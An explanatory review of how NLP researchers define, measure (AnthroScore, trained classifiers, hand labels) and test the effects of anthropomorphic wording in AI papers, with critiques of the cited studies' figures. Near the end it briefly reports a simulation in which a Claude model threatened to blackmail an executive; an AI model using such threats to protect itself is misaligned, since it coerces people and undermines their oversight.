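# Anthropomorphic language in AI research papers: how NLP researchers measure and criticize it

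## What counts as anthropomorphic language, and why NLP researchers object to it

Anthropomorphic language attributes human traits, mental states or actions to something that is not human. A typical example in natural language processing (NLP), the branch of computer science concerned with programs for text and speech, is "the model struggles with X", which passes for ordinary technical English. The researcher has usually measured a low score on some set of test items. "Struggles" adds effort, and some distress that the effort isn't paying off, and a low score is evidence of neither. *ANTHROSCORE* (Cheng, Gligorić et al., 2024), which introduces an automatic measure of such wording, suggests writing instead that the model's performance is poor in a given setting. It also points out that "struggles" is anthropomorphic even though it makes the model look weak, because it implies a feeling,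 so the objection is not limited to wording that exaggerates a model's abilities.

Cheng and colleagues take their definition from Tipler and Ruscher (2014), and it names three human capacities: feeling emotion and pain, acting to affect one's environment, and thinking and holding beliefs. They sort common verbs from research abstracts into these categories, with "suffer" and "struggle" under feeling, "steer" and "tackle" under acting, and "learn", "decide" and "deceive" under thinking.

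Acting is the hardest criterion to apply because, taken literally, even a thermostat acts on its environment, and nearly every sentence with a program as its subject would count. Inie, Druga and colleagues (2024), in *From "AI" to Probabilistic Automation*, therefore look for some degree of intention or independence, since machines can actively process many things without anyone crediting them with human abilities. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) gives a similar rule in its instructions for a language model (a program that predicts text) that flags such phrases. A phrase counts if its verb belongs mainly to people, as in "the AI thinks", or if it presents the system as independently doing something meaningful. "AI creates content" counts, while "AI is used to create content" is less anthropomorphic. Being the grammatical subject is not enough, and a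 denial such as "AI does not understand language" is not an endorsement. Yet the same instructions class "The model answers the question" as anthropomorphic, though a reader could just as well take it as a plain report of what the program did, so any count of anthropomorphic language depends on which actions the researchers chose to include.

Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* that grammar could also strengthen anthropomorphism, though it might not cause it. In their example, "ChatGPT says that Paris is the capital of France", the verb "says" gives its subject the role of an agent, which readers may take for an intentional speaker.

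All of these examples are anthropomorphism by description, human-like wording that people use about a system. Inie and colleagues separate it from anthropomorphism by design, the human-like features that developers build into a system, such as a voice, a first name or output that contains "I". A finding that people trust a chatbot more when it has a warm voice is therefore not evidence that "the model understands" misleads the readers of a paper.

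### An old complaint

In 1976, the computer scientist Drew McDermott coined the term "wishful mnemonics" for names that programmers give to parts of a program after the abilities they hope those parts have. Mitchell (2021) quotes him in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*. A researcher who calls the main loop of his program UNDERSTAND is, McDermott wrote, "(until proven innocent) merely begging the question". The name doesn't change how the computer runs the loop, but McDermott expected it to mislead many people, especially the researcher. He suggested calling the loop G0034 instead and seeing whether the researcher could still convince anybody that it implements some part of understanding.

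Edsger Dijkstra, a pioneer of programming theory, objected on more technical grounds. In his 1985 talk *On anthropomorphism in science*, he told philosophers in Texas that computing science was "cursed by a rampant anthropomorphism". He had once walked out of a conference lecture after a sentence that began "When this guy wants to talk to that guy...", which referred to two components of a computer network. He argued that programmers who identify with a component start to trace what it might do next, step by step. The number of possible sequences grows very quickly, so they miss some and the design ends up full of bugs. He wanted programmers to reason about the program text as a formal object, without picturing it running. This is an unusually specific account of how a metaphor could damage research, but Dijkstra supported it with his own experience, not with a comparison of programmers who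 did and did not talk that way.

Phil Agre, who had tried to reform AI research from within, made a broader version of the point in 1997. In passages quoted in the blog post *wishful mnemonics* (2023), he describes the practical purpose of AI as building systems "whose operation can be narrated using intentional vocabulary", such as reasoning, planning and choosing. He argues that because these words are vague, a method can seem widely applicable even when a particular use of it depends on wildly unreasonable assumptions. The vagueness also keeps designers from thinking of alternatives to their existing techniques. Agre did not think anyone was being deliberately deceptive.

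Mitchell argues that anthropomorphic words can mislead the public and the press even when researchers mean them as shorthand, as IBM's scientists do when they say their Watson program "reads". She adds that the words can unconsciously shape how experts judge a system's resemblance to human intelligence, a psychological claim that she illustrates but doesn't test. Her argument about benchmarks, the standard test sets on which researchers compare systems, is stronger. A program that beats the human score on the "General Language Understanding Evaluation" has beaten it only on some limited tasks, but the name can lead people to conclude much more.

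Bender (2024), in *Resisting Dehumanization in the Age of ‘AI’*, traces how one such conclusion spread from a research paper to the press. The researchers who built SuperGLUE, a benchmark of the same kind, called it a "rigorous test of language understanding". In 2021 a Microsoft blog post announced that the company's model DeBERTa had surpassed human performance on SuperGLUE, and said that the model "needs to understand the causal relationship" between statements to get the right answer. The media then reported that Microsoft's model had outperformed humans in natural language understanding. Bender objects that many such tasks lack construct validity, meaning that nobody has established that a high score requires the ability a person would use to get it.

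In *Climbing towards NLU* (2020), Bender, a linguist, and Alexander Koller criticized how researchers use the word "understand". They collected sentences from research papers, including one about training "a model that understands sentence relationships", from the paper that introduced Google's language model BERT. They argued that such a sentence is a gross overclaim if "understands" means what it means when said of people, and that researchers who intend it as a technical term should define it.

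One argument behind this objection is that a system cannot learn meaning from text alone. Bender and Koller define meaning as a relation, M ⊆ E × I, that pairs each expression *e* with the communicative intents *i* that people can use it to evoke. Understanding means getting from *e* to *i*. Training data that consist only of expressions contain one half of each pair, and Bender and Koller argue that no amount of such data can supply the other half. They illustrate this with a clever octopus that taps the telegraph cable between two stranded islanders. It learns to predict their replies well and can bluff its way through small talk. But when one islander begs for help using some sticks to fend off a bear, the octopus cannot help, because it has never connected the words with any objects.

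That argument covers fewer systems now than it did in 2020. Bender and Koller allowed that a system with access to photographs, or to data that explicitly mark relations of meaning, might learn some meaning, and developers now routinely train models on images, human ratings and the results of running code. GPT-2, which they tested on the bear question, produced "You're not going to get away with this!", while current models give usable advice. But the choice they put to authors doesn't depend on the octopus argument, so someone who writes "understands" about a very capable model should still explain what the word means there.

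### Why people personify machines, and what "Mirages" recommends

Abercrombie, Cercas Curry and colleagues (2023) moved the objection from single verbs to whole products in *Mirages. On Anthropomorphism in Dialogue Systems*. This position paper supports a recommendation with findings from psychology, linguistics and human-computer interaction, and reports no experiment of its own. It is mostly about anthropomorphism by design, in particular what chatbots and voice assistants output.

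The psychologist Nicholas Epley and his colleagues proposed in 2007 that anthropomorphism may be a default. People know their own experience best, so they apply it to other things and correct the result as they learn more about them. That would explain why the tendency is strongest in childhood. Two motives add to it. People want to predict what a thing will do, which is easier if it seems to have intentions (Epley calls this motive effectance). They also want company, so lonely people may be more prone to anthropomorphism.

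Features of the system then strengthen this tendency. Abercrombie and colleagues compare these features to patches of paint that at some point add up to a face, and reject the idea of a threshold above which a system becomes anthropomorphic. One feature is voice. Google's telephone system Duplex hesitated so naturally that people believed they were talking to a human. Another is content, such as opinions, expressions of sympathy, the pronoun "I", and claims to a life that no program has. In one study they cite, crowd-workers rated 20 to 30 percent of the utterances of nine dialogue systems as impossible for a machine. Style also matters. A phrase like "I'm not sure but..." corrects the impression that the output is always reliable, but it makes the output sound more human. The last feature is the role that designers give the system, often that of a secretary or an expert.

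Abercrombie and colleagues make a stronger case for some harms than for others. They cite research in which natural-sounding responses led people to trust answers without good reason, and they worry most about children, the elderly and the isolated. Following a UNESCO report, they argue that assistants with female voices reinforce the stereotype of women as subservient. They also argue that systems built around white, affluent American speech push other speakers to change how they talk. This last harm has the weakest link to personification, since a speech recognizer that fails on a dialect would do so with or without a persona, and they say only that personification could make matters worse.

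They make four recommendations. First, developers should recognize that people will personify anything that produces language, and should avoid needless cues. Second, they should ask whether a human-like tool suits the use at all, since shouting at a robot vacuum cleaner is less worrying than confiding in a product sold as "empathetic". Third, they should reconsider the research goal of making systems indistinguishable from people. Fourth, they should avoid describing their systems in anthropomorphic terms.

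Only this last recommendation and a short passage on terminology concern the wording of papers, and the terminology passage is partly about chatbots that use words like "think" and "know" about themselves. Abercrombie and colleagues suggest that descriptions of a system can influence people more than the content of its output does, but they cite no experiment that compares the two. "Mirages" therefore does not provide evidence that verbs in abstracts cause harm.

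### Sorting the sentences

For work on descriptions, the categories of Inie and colleagues are more useful. They found four in earlier literature:

- **Cognizer:** the wording gives the machine a capacity to perceive, think or experience, as when it "knows" or "believes".
- **Agency:** the machine performs an action with some independence, as when it "monitors" or "chooses".
- **Biological metaphor:** the wording borrows from bodies, as in "neurons" and "synapses".
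- **Communicator:** the machine takes part in conversation, as when users "ask" it things and it "tells" them things.

To decide whether a verb belongs to the cognizer or communicator group, researchers looked it up in FrameNet, a database that records the roles associated with each word. If a verb has a role for someone who thinks, and the sentence puts a program in that role, the sentence anthropomorphizes the program.

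The table applies these categories, and the three capacities from Cheng and colleagues, to five phrases.

| Phrase | Quoted or discussed by | Capacity | Category |
|---|---|---|---|
| "a model that understands sentence relationships" | Bender and Koller | Thinking | Cognizer |
| "the system must decide whether to admit it or reject it" | Cheng and colleagues | Thinking and acting | Cognizer and agency |
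| "digital neurons digest all data" | Inie and colleagues | None directly | Biological metaphor |
| "ChatGPT says that Paris is the capital of France" | Freire and colleagues | Acting | Communicator and agency |
| "the model struggles with X" | Cheng and colleagues | Feeling | None clearly; cognizer at a stretch |

Inie and colleagues acknowledge that their four categories overlap. "Decide" makes the machine both an agent and a thinker, and "see" is both a biological metaphor and an attribution of cognition. They also don't expect the categories to cover everything, and "struggles" shows one gap, since there is no category for emotion. A scheme based on human capacities would instead miss "neurons", which name a body part. Two researchers who each used one of the two schemes could therefore get different totals from the same abstracts without either making a mistake.

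The overlaps also make clean rewriting difficult. For an experiment on trust, Inie and colleagues wrote paired product descriptions. In one pair, an app "understands your dining preferences" in the first version and "creates a model of your dining inclinations" in the second. The second version no longer presents the app as a cognizer, but the app still does the creating. The researchers accepted this deliberately because they were changing only one category at a time.

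### Four claims inside the objection

People who object to anthropomorphic language usually make several claims at once, and the claims need different kinds of evidence. Showing that the language is common requires counting it in a fair sample of papers, using a stated rule. Showing that it is increasing requires applying the same rule to many years of papers, then checking whether authors changed how they write or whether the subfields that always wrote this way grew.

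Testing whether anthropomorphic language misleads readers requires an experiment in which people read versions of a text that differ only in wording and then report what they believe. Counting how often the language appears cannot show this. Inie and colleagues list misplaced trust, overestimation of abilities that nobody has demonstrated, and confusion about who is accountable when a system fails as alleged effects. The choice of readers also matters, because a specialist may read a phrase as a dead metaphor while a newspaper reader takes it literally.

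McDermott, Dijkstra and Agre cared most about the claim that anthropomorphic language misdirects research, which is also the hardest claim to test. Someone would have to show that researchers who thought in these terms chose worse problems, or overlooked better methods, than comparable researchers who did not. This claim is also independent of the one about readers, since the language could mislead specialists for years without misleading anyone outside the field.

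## Measuring anthropomorphic language in research papers

Counting anthropomorphic language in several hundred thousand abstracts requires an automatic method. A simple search for a list of suspicious verbs would wrongly count "understands" in "the reader understands" and miss any phrase not on the list. AnthroScore, a measure that Cheng and colleagues published in 2024, removes the system's name from a sentence and measures how well a human pronoun would fit in its place, so it doesn't need a list of verbs.

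### How AnthroScore works

English speakers mostly use "he" and "she" for people and "it" for things, so the rest of a sentence often gives away which kind of subject it expects. Earlier researchers had used a masked language model, which predicts a hidden word from the rest of the sentence, to detect dehumanizing language in political speeches about immigration. Cheng and colleagues treat anthropomorphism as the reverse process and adapt the method:

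1. They choose names for the thing of interest. For research papers in general these are "algorithm", "system", "model", "approach", "network", "software", "architecture" and "framework". A grammar parser finds the sentences in which one of them is a subject or object.
2. They replace the name with a blank.
3. RoBERTa, a small masked language model from 2019, assigns a probability to each word that could fill the blank. Adding up the probabilities of "he", "she", "him" and "her" gives P_human, and adding up those of "it" and "its" gives P_non-human.
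4. The score of the sentence is the natural logarithm of the ratio, A = ln(P_human / P_non-human).
5. The score of an abstract, or of a whole archive, is the average of A over its sentences.

A score of 0 means that the two groups of pronouns fit equally well, and a score of 1 means that the human pronouns are about 2.7 times as likely. Suppose an abstract has two sentences that name a system, with these made-up probabilities:

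| Sentence with the name removed | P_human | P_non-human | A |
|---|---|---|---|
| "We evaluate ___ on three datasets." | 0.02 | 0.08 | ln 0.25 = -1.39 |
| "___ struggles to understand long questions." | 0.06 | 0.02 | ln 3 = 1.10 |

The average is -0.14, so the abstract leans slightly towards "it". In both rows, RoBERTa assigns at least 90 percent of the probability to words on neither list, and the score ignores that share. A sentence where any pronoun would sound odd therefore counts as much as one where a pronoun fits naturally.

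### The first count

Cheng and colleagues scored 601,964 abstracts from the computer science and statistics sections of arXiv, a site where researchers post their papers, and 55,185 from the ACL Anthology, the main archive of papers in computational linguistics and NLP. Both sets begin in 2007. Average scores rose over time in both, with a rank correlation between year and score of 0.54 for arXiv and 0.63 for the ACL Anthology. A rank correlation measures how consistently scores rise over the years, not by how much, so both increases could be small.

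Cheng and colleagues link the increases in the ACL Anthology to landmarks in neural NLP, including the releases of word2vec in 2013 and BERT in 2018. I would not put much weight on this link, because they mark landmarks in six of about fifteen years, so almost any increase would fall close to one.

Among the ten largest arXiv categories, "computation and language", which covers NLP, had the highest average score for anthropomorphic language, followed by computer vision. Papers that mention language models scored higher than other papers. Within those papers, names such as "GPT-3" and "LLMs" scored higher than generic words like "system", though still well below words for people. Statistical methodology was near the bottom, even though statisticians use many of the same tools as machine learning researchers, which suggests that those tools can be described in less anthropomorphic terms.

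Cheng and colleagues also scored 13,719 news headlines, with their opening lines, from articles that cite the arXiv papers. The headlines scored higher than the abstracts in all ten large categories but showed no significant rise over time. That doesn't rule out a rise, because the news set contained only about 3,000 usable sentences, compared with about 950,000 from arXiv. In *AI as We Describe It*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2025) later applied the same approach to public discussion of language models in health from December 2022 to December 2024. They found that anthropomorphism varied more on TikTok and Reddit than in news articles and research press releases.

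### From average scores to percentages

Because an average of log ratios is hard to picture, Ibrahim and Cheng (2026) turned AnthroScore into a yes/no measure in *Thinking beyond the anthropomorphic paradigm benefits LLM research*. They count an abstract as anthropomorphic if at least one of its sentences scores above zero. The abstract in the table above meets this criterion, even though its average is negative.

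They applied this rule to 158,847 computer science papers posted on arXiv between January 2023 and December 2024. The share of anthropomorphic abstracts rose from 34 to 40 percent. Among papers that mention large language models it rose from just over 40 to 48 percent. In the ACL Anthology the share went from 5 percent in 2007 to 11 percent in 2022. (Their introduction puts the growth since 2007 at about 150 percent. Going from 5 to 11 is growth of 120 percent, and rounding could just about explain the gap.)

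The arXiv percentages have a bigger problem. The vertical axis of the figure that plots them runs only from 12 to 30 percent, and all four numbers in the text fall outside that range. They are also hard to reconcile with the ACL Anthology numbers. By the same rule, 11 percent of NLP abstracts were anthropomorphic in 2022 and 34 percent of computer science abstracts were in January 2023, although NLP had the highest average of the large arXiv categories in the earlier study. ChatGPT's release at the end of November 2022 could hardly have tripled the rate within weeks. A starting value near the bottom of the figure's axis would match the ACL Anthology much better, so I suspect the error is in the text. The text and the figure agree that the share rose, so I would cite only the increase.

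Under this rule, the percentage can also rise because authors mention their models more often, even if they phrase each sentence as they did before. Suppose each sentence naming a system has a 10 percent chance of scoring above zero. An abstract with two such sentences then qualifies 19 percent of the time, and one with four qualifies 34 percent of the time. Ibrahim and Cheng report no adjustment for this effect.

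### Hand labels and a trained classifier

For *Exploring Supervised Approaches to the Detection of Anthropomorphic Language* (2025), Shardlow, Williams and colleagues started by having three students label 3,584 sentences from the abstracts of long papers at ACL 2022, the field's main conference, as well as 49 news articles about AI from 2023. Each student spent about 100 hours labelling. Two students labelled each document, and an academic reviewed the labels and settled disagreements.

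The labels distinguish ambiguous from explicit anthropomorphism. In ambiguous cases, such as "the model learnt the class labels", an expert sees a metaphor where a lay reader might not. Explicit cases, such as "the model understands", plainly attribute a human ability to the model. Shardlow and colleagues chose not to calculate how often the students agreed, because they regard the task as subjective. That view is defensible, but readers can't tell how different the totals would be with three other students.

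According to the paper's summary, 74 percent of ACL abstracts contain some anthropomorphic description. But in its results table, 36.0 percent have none, which leaves 64 percent. Most of those contain only ambiguous cases, and 12.6 percent of all abstracts contain an explicit one. The 12.6 percent figure is the relevant one for concerns about papers that plainly credit software with human abilities.

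Anthropomorphism is about equally common in news articles and abstracts when counted by sentence, appearing in 24.5 percent of news sentences and 22.7 percent of abstract sentences. A much higher share of news articles than abstracts contain some anthropomorphism (88 percent of news articles do), but news articles are also longer, with about 15 labelled sentences each compared with about six per abstract. Explicit anthropomorphism is more common in the news, at 7.3 percent of sentences compared with 2.9 percent in abstracts.

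To extend the labels to other years, Shardlow and colleagues scored every sentence 0 (none), 0.5 (ambiguous) or 1 (explicit) and averaged the scores for each abstract. They then trained XLNet, a language model from 2019, to predict the average from the text. On 119 held-out abstracts, its predictions correlated with the hand-labelled scores at 0.52 and accounted for 23 percent of the variance. They also prompted three general-purpose language models to do the labelling, but concluded that these weren't suitable. Models have improved a great deal since, so that conclusion may no longer hold.

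They ran the classifier on 44,870 abstracts in the ACL Anthology from 1990 to 2023, and the average score rose at every venue. For most venues, though, the data start only in 2016 or 2017. The earlier trend is based on data from LREC, a conference on language resources, and a mixed group of workshops and smaller conferences. LREC had the lowest scores throughout, probably because authors describing a dataset have less to personify.

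As a check, four of the researchers each read the same 100 abstracts, 25 from each quarter of the range of scores, without seeing the classifier's predictions. They found some anthropomorphism in 13 of their 100 judgments for the lowest quarter, 30 for the second, 43 for the third, and 51 for the highest. The classifier therefore puts groups of abstracts in the right order, but it is a poor guide to any single abstract, because the researchers found no anthropomorphism in nearly half of their judgments of the top-scoring abstracts. Shardlow and colleagues accordingly claim only the broad trends.

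### Does AnthroScore agree with human readers?

Cheng and colleagues checked their measure on 400 sentences, 300 drawn at random and 100 chosen to cover the range of scores. Two of the researchers marked whether each sentence implied any of the three human capacities in their definition, without seeing the scores. On the random set they agreed only moderately at first (a kappa of 0.40, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). After they discussed their disagreements and labelled the sentences again, kappa rose to 0.87, which mostly shows that two people can agree on a shared rule.

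Sentences that they marked as anthropomorphic were significantly more likely to score above the average of their set. Converting the reported chi-square statistics into correlations gives a modest association of about 0.24 for the random set and 0.34 for the other one. The random set's average was -3.28, which means RoBERTa gives "it" about 27 times the probability of a human pronoun, so a sentence could score above average even if "it" was still much more likely. The test did not examine a cut-off of zero, which Ibrahim and Cheng use for their percentages.

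The scores also differ from the annotators' judgments on "learn". The two annotators decided that a model learning patterns from data is not anthropomorphism, since that is what such models are for. But "learn" is one of the verbs most typical of high-scoring sentences, and it is very common in machine learning papers.

"Understand" is more common in high-scoring sentences, as expected, but "know" and "assume" are more common in low-scoring ones. "Achieve", "show" and "aim" are typical of high-scoring sentences in arXiv abstracts but of low-scoring ones in the ACL Anthology. When Cheng and colleagues removed all sentences with reporting verbs, as in "the model demonstrates", the main patterns remained, so those verbs alone do not explain the results.

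AnthroScore's own examples of high-scoring sentences include one from the news that begins "Large language models don't actually think and tend to make elementary mistakes". AnthroScore has no step that handles negation, so a sentence denying that a model thinks can score as high as one asserting it. The quoted sentence may still deserve its high score, because it goes on to say that the models "make things up", which is anthropomorphic by most definitions.

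Shardlow and colleagues ran the only direct comparison between AnthroScore and a large set of hand labels by other people, and found a correlation of 0.19. The comparison may be unfair, mainly because they searched for names from Cheng and colleagues' list for language models, which has entries like "GPT-3" and "LLMs", instead of the general list, which includes "model" and "system". That version of AnthroScore can score little or nothing in an abstract that only refers to "our model", while the students who did the hand labeling could label every sentence.

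They also rescaled AnthroScore to run from 0 to 1. The hand-labelled scores are mostly close to 0, so rescaled values can be far off even where the order is right. AnthroScore's average error was 0.72, compared with 0.09 for the classifier, but this comparison is close to meaningless because of the rescaling. The rescaling doesn't explain the low correlation, though, because a linear rescaling leaves a correlation unchanged. Someone should rerun the test with the general list. Until then, the correlation of 0.19 is a reason to be cautious about AnthroScore but not enough to refute it.

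In *A Linguistically Grounded Evaluation of Anthropomorphic Language Detection in AI Research*, a master's thesis from Amsterdam, Lonke (2025) built a set of sentences that express anthropomorphism through different grammatical structures, and found that methods which don't learn from hand labels fail on some of them. Lonke also questions whether a language model can detect anthropomorphic wording reliably if its own training text is full of it. A model trained on many instances of "it decided" will assign "it" a high probability there, which would lower the scores. Cheng and colleagues accept this point and therefore call their results a lower bound.

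A different bias appears in *Breaking the Illusion of Identity in LLM Tooling* (2026), which adapts AnthroScore to chatbot output. "It" has grammatical uses that "he" and "she" lack, as in "it is clear that", and these raise the non-human probability whatever the sentence is about. If this also happens in abstracts, a score of zero isn't neutral, and that is one more reason to trust comparisons between groups of papers over any percentage.

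### Changed wording or changed subjects?

Random errors on single abstracts matter less for a trend because they largely cancel out over thousands of papers. An error that grows over the years would still distort the trend, and the papers' subject matter is an obvious source of such an error.

Cheng and colleagues found a significant rise in anthropomorphic language within only one of the ten largest arXiv categories, machine learning, yet the overall average also went up. This can happen when high-scoring fields make up a growing share of papers. For example, if two fields have constant averages of -2 and -4, and the first grows from 20 to 50 percent of all papers, the combined average rises from -3.6 to -3.0. Cheng and colleagues conclude that there are many more machine learning papers and that the language within machine learning also became more anthropomorphic.

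The arXiv category for NLP was one of the nine without a significant rise, while the ACL Anthology, which covers the same field, had the clearer trend of the two archives. A change of subjects within NLP could explain this. The Anthology's earlier papers are more often about linguistics, and Ibrahim and Cheng found the lowest rates of anthropomorphic abstracts in topics such as syntax, semantics and discourse. They found the highest rates in interpretability (the study of how models work internally), ethics and dialogue systems. Shardlow and colleagues raise the same possibility about their own trend. Their classifier may be especially affected by such a change because it was trained only on abstracts from 2022 and could have learned to treat the vocabulary of neural models as a sign of anthropomorphism.

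The best evidence that changing topics don't explain the whole increase is the rise from just over 40 to 48 percent among papers on large language models, where the broad topic stayed the same. But this category also changed between 2023 and 2024, as more of its papers dealt with agents and step-by-step reasoning, which are hard to describe without verbs of action and thought. A convincing test would compare papers on the same narrow task, such as machine translation, across many years. None of these studies reports such a comparison.

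Authors' wording may also have changed because software now edits it. Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying large language model usage in scientific papers*, analysed 1,121,912 papers from January 2020 to September 2024 and estimated a steady increase in text modified by language models. *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* (2026) tracks 20 words that these models use unusually often. Their frequency in arXiv abstracts rose from 0.240 percent in 2015 to 0.548 percent in 2025, with most of the growth after 2022. Neither study measures anthropomorphism, but if editing tools tend to insert phrases like "the model excels at", anthropomorphism scores for 2023 and 2024 would rise for reasons that have little to do with how researchers think about their systems.

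The same 20 words are about twice as frequent in abstracts, where authors promote their work, as in the body of a paper. All the counts of anthropomorphic language in papers described here use only abstracts, so they may not hold for the methods and results sections.

The latest of these counts ends in December 2024, and there appears to be none yet for 2025 or 2026. Since then, AI agents have started to carry out long tasks with little supervision, and verbs like "decides" and "plans" have become harder to avoid, so the raw percentage has probably not fallen.

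## Testing whether the wording changes what readers believe

To test whether anthropomorphic wording misleads readers, researchers randomly assign people to read an anthropomorphic or a plain version of the same text, then compare what the two groups believe. Random assignment matters because people who seek out a certain kind of article about AI may already hold different views.

The difficult part is changing the wording without changing the content. In a 2026 experiment with 815 readers, the researchers made two kinds of edits. They replaced verbs that belong mainly to people, and they rewrote sentences so that people use the system instead of the system acting by itself. With both edits, "AI is crafting content" becomes "AI is being used to produce content":

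| | Verb that suggests a person | Plainer verb |
|---|---|---|
| System acts | "AI is crafting content." | "AI is producing content." |
| People use the system | "AI is being used to craft content." | "AI is being used to produce content." |

The researchers count only the bottom-right sentence as non-anthropomorphic. Even this pair isn't perfectly matched, because that sentence implies that somebody is in charge and "AI is crafting content" doesn't.

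### A choice between invented products

Inie and colleagues ran two studies with 954 participants in total. They invented eight pairs of products, such as two shopping apps or two drones, and described each product in fewer than 80 words. For each pair, they randomly assigned anthropomorphic wording to one product and plain wording to the other, and participants had to pick one. For "personal trust", participants chose the product they would be more likely to trust as users. For "general trust", they chose the one they expected to give its users better output.

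This design separates the effect of the wording from the appeal of the product. In the first study, 258 of 320 participants trusted the shopping app Shoppr more than its rival WardrobEase. Of those 258, 133 had seen the anthropomorphic description of Shoppr and 125 the plain one, so the wording can't have mattered much.

Across both studies, participants chose the anthropomorphic version 2,544 times (51.0 percent) and the plain version 2,441 times for personal trust. For general trust, the counts were 2,529 (50.9 percent) and 2,439. If all choices were independent, the 95 percent range for personal trust would be about 49.6 to 52.4 percent, which is consistent with a slight preference but not a large one. The counts are safer to cite than the p-values, some of which the paper prints inconsistently. For personal trust in the second study, the text gives a p-value of 0.56 and a table gives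 "2.1", which is impossible for a probability, while the counts imply about 0.2.

The first study did seem to find one kind of wording that worked. Participants preferred descriptions that presented the product as a cognizer, something that knows or understands. However, each category of wording appeared only with certain products, so Inie and colleagues swapped the categories for the second study. These are the shares of personal-trust choices that went to the anthropomorphic version, calculated from their counts:

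| Products | Wording in study 1 | Share | Wording in study 2 | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommender systems, personal assistants | Cognizer | 56.5% | Agency | 55.0% |
| Autonomous vehicles, drones | Agency | 47.3% | Biological metaphor | 49.2% |
| Legal advice, health diagnosis | Biological metaphor | 47.6% | Communicator | 51.1% |
| Tutors, shopping apps | Communicator | 51.6% | Cognizer | 49.8% |

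In the second study, participants still preferred the recommender systems and personal assistants after their wording changed, and cognizer wording did not increase the preference for tutors and shopping apps. This suggests that the preference depended on the products rather than on words like "understands". That explanation is also shaky, though, because for general trust the preference for the same products disappeared in the second study (304 choices against 305).

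Participants' comments suggest that plain wording can mislead readers too. The anthropomorphic description of Cameron, an email assistant, described it as powered by artificial intelligence, while the plain one used the phrase "automatic pattern matching" instead. One participant who chose the plain version wrote, "I'd trust it more than any AI", apparently without realizing that Cameron was supposed to be AI. Another favored a legal product, believing it didn't use neural networks, but the plain version had only renamed them "weighted networks". Because some of the descriptions differed in whether readers recognized the product as AI, distrust of AI could have hidden an effect of the human-like verbs.

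A forced choice also cannot show how much anyone trusts either product. Some participants said they had picked the lesser of two evils, often the product that would do less damage if it failed.

### Longer texts and evidence for no effect

The 2026 experiment used longer and more realistic texts, taken from real explainers, news features and company announcements. The researchers also wrote the instructions that class "The model answers the question" as anthropomorphic. They recruited 815 people in the United States without a computer science background. Of these, 718 read seven to eight pages about either language models or recommendation systems, in an anthropomorphic or a plain version, and had to answer comprehension questions about them.

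Participants also answered a survey before and after reading, which the researchers used to measure 13 outcomes. These covered responsibility for harm caused by AI, loss of human control, the replacement of doctors, teachers and human company, the value of safety testing, and the overall effect of AI on society. To estimate the effect of the wording on each outcome, the researchers subtracted the average change among readers of the plain version from that among readers of the anthropomorphic version. For example, ratings of AI's effect on society rose by 0.13 points on a five-point scale after either version of the language-model text, so the estimated effect was zero.

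An ordinary significance test can fail to find a difference simply because a study has too few participants. The researchers therefore calculated Bayes factors, which compare how well two hypotheses fit the data:

BF₀₁ = p(data | no effect) / p(data | some effect)

A value of 8 means the data are eight times as likely if the wording has no effect as if it has one. By convention, a value above 3 is moderate evidence for no effect, above 10 is strong evidence, and between 1/3 and 3 is inconclusive. When the researchers pooled the data for the two technologies, they found moderate evidence for no effect on 12 of the 13 outcomes, with values from 3.8 to 9.2. The result for the other outcome, whether AI will be as good as human teachers in 10 to 20 years, was inconclusive at 1.8.

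These numbers depend on what "some effect" means. The researchers assumed a bell curve of possible effects centered on zero, with a standard deviation of one eighth of the scale's width, or half a point on the five-point questions. This seems generous for a change of verbs. When they repeated the analysis with a curve half as wide, the number of outcomes with at least moderate evidence for no effect fell from seven to two for language models and from ten to three for recommendation systems. The data are therefore much stronger evidence against sizeable effects than against small ones.

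The researchers had the other 97 participants read about the dangers of AI, to check whether reading could change these answers at all. The texts included an interview with the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton and a report of a simulation in which Anthropic's Claude model threatened to blackmail an executive. Afterwards, the participants' average rating of AI's effect on society fell by 0.40 points and their average confidence in safety testing fell by 0.32 points.

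The researchers only compared answers before and after reading, with no control group, so they cannot separate the effect of the text from other reasons people might answer differently the second time. One such reason is that the second survey asked different questions for some outcomes. Scores for loss of control fell in all five groups, probably because the later questions were more extreme (one was about people no longer being able to turn AI off).

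The other four groups answered the same surveys, and their raw average scores rose slightly on both outcomes. Compared with those groups, the text on dangers lowered both scores by about half a point. This comparison is more convincing evidence of a shift than the published test. It also shows that the assumed effects were large, since half a point is roughly the effect of reading several pages on AI catastrophe. Replacing "producing" with "crafting" is unlikely to have as large an effect.

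Participants didn't seem to adopt the wording either. Before and after reading, they described a picture of a chatbot conversation, and a language model counted the anthropomorphic phrases in their descriptions. The count changed by about the same amount for both versions of the language-model text (a Bayes factor of 18 in favor of no difference). The result for the recommendation-system text was inconclusive.

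### Experiments that did find effects

Other experiments found that the way an AI is described can change how people assign blame or credit. In *Who Gets Credit for AI-Generated Art?*, Epstein, Levine and colleagues (2020) told participants how an artwork was made, describing the AI either as a tool that a human artist used or as an artist in its own right. Participants who read the second version held the human artist less responsible, and held both the AI and the technologist who had created the algorithm more responsible. They also gave the technologist a larger share of a hypothetical award or fine. But describing the AI as an artist may also imply that the human did less of the work, in which case readers were right to give the human less credit.

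Petersen and Almor (2025), in *Agentive linguistic framing affects responsibility assignments toward AIs and their creators*, used two stories that were more alike. Their 122 students read about "Dr. A.I.", a language model whose dangerous advice put several patients in hospital. In one version it "made an error when it recommended" the cure, and in the other the recommendation "was generated by Dr A.I." The average responsibility assigned to the AI, on a scale up to 100, was almost the same in the first version (49.9) as in the second (49.1). But students with little experience of AI blamed the AI more after reading the first version.

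This evidence is fairly weak. It rests on an interaction with a p-value of 0.032 in a small sample, and the two versions differ in content as well as wording, because only one calls the advice an error. Petersen and Almor also report that the first version reduced the responsibility assigned to the company, yet the raw average was higher for the first version (72) than for the second (69).

The 2026 experiment found moderate evidence that wording did not change how much responsibility readers assigned to AI systems. This may be compatible with the results of Epstein and colleagues and of Petersen and Almor, who asked about the event that participants had just read about. The 2026 participants judged new situations, such as a restaurant chatbot that gives wrong information about allergies. Wording could affect how readers interpret one story without changing their views of AI in general. Petersen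 and Almor describe earlier research outside AI that supports the narrower effect. Readers blamed a woman more after reading that she "toppled the candle" than after reading that "the candle toppled".

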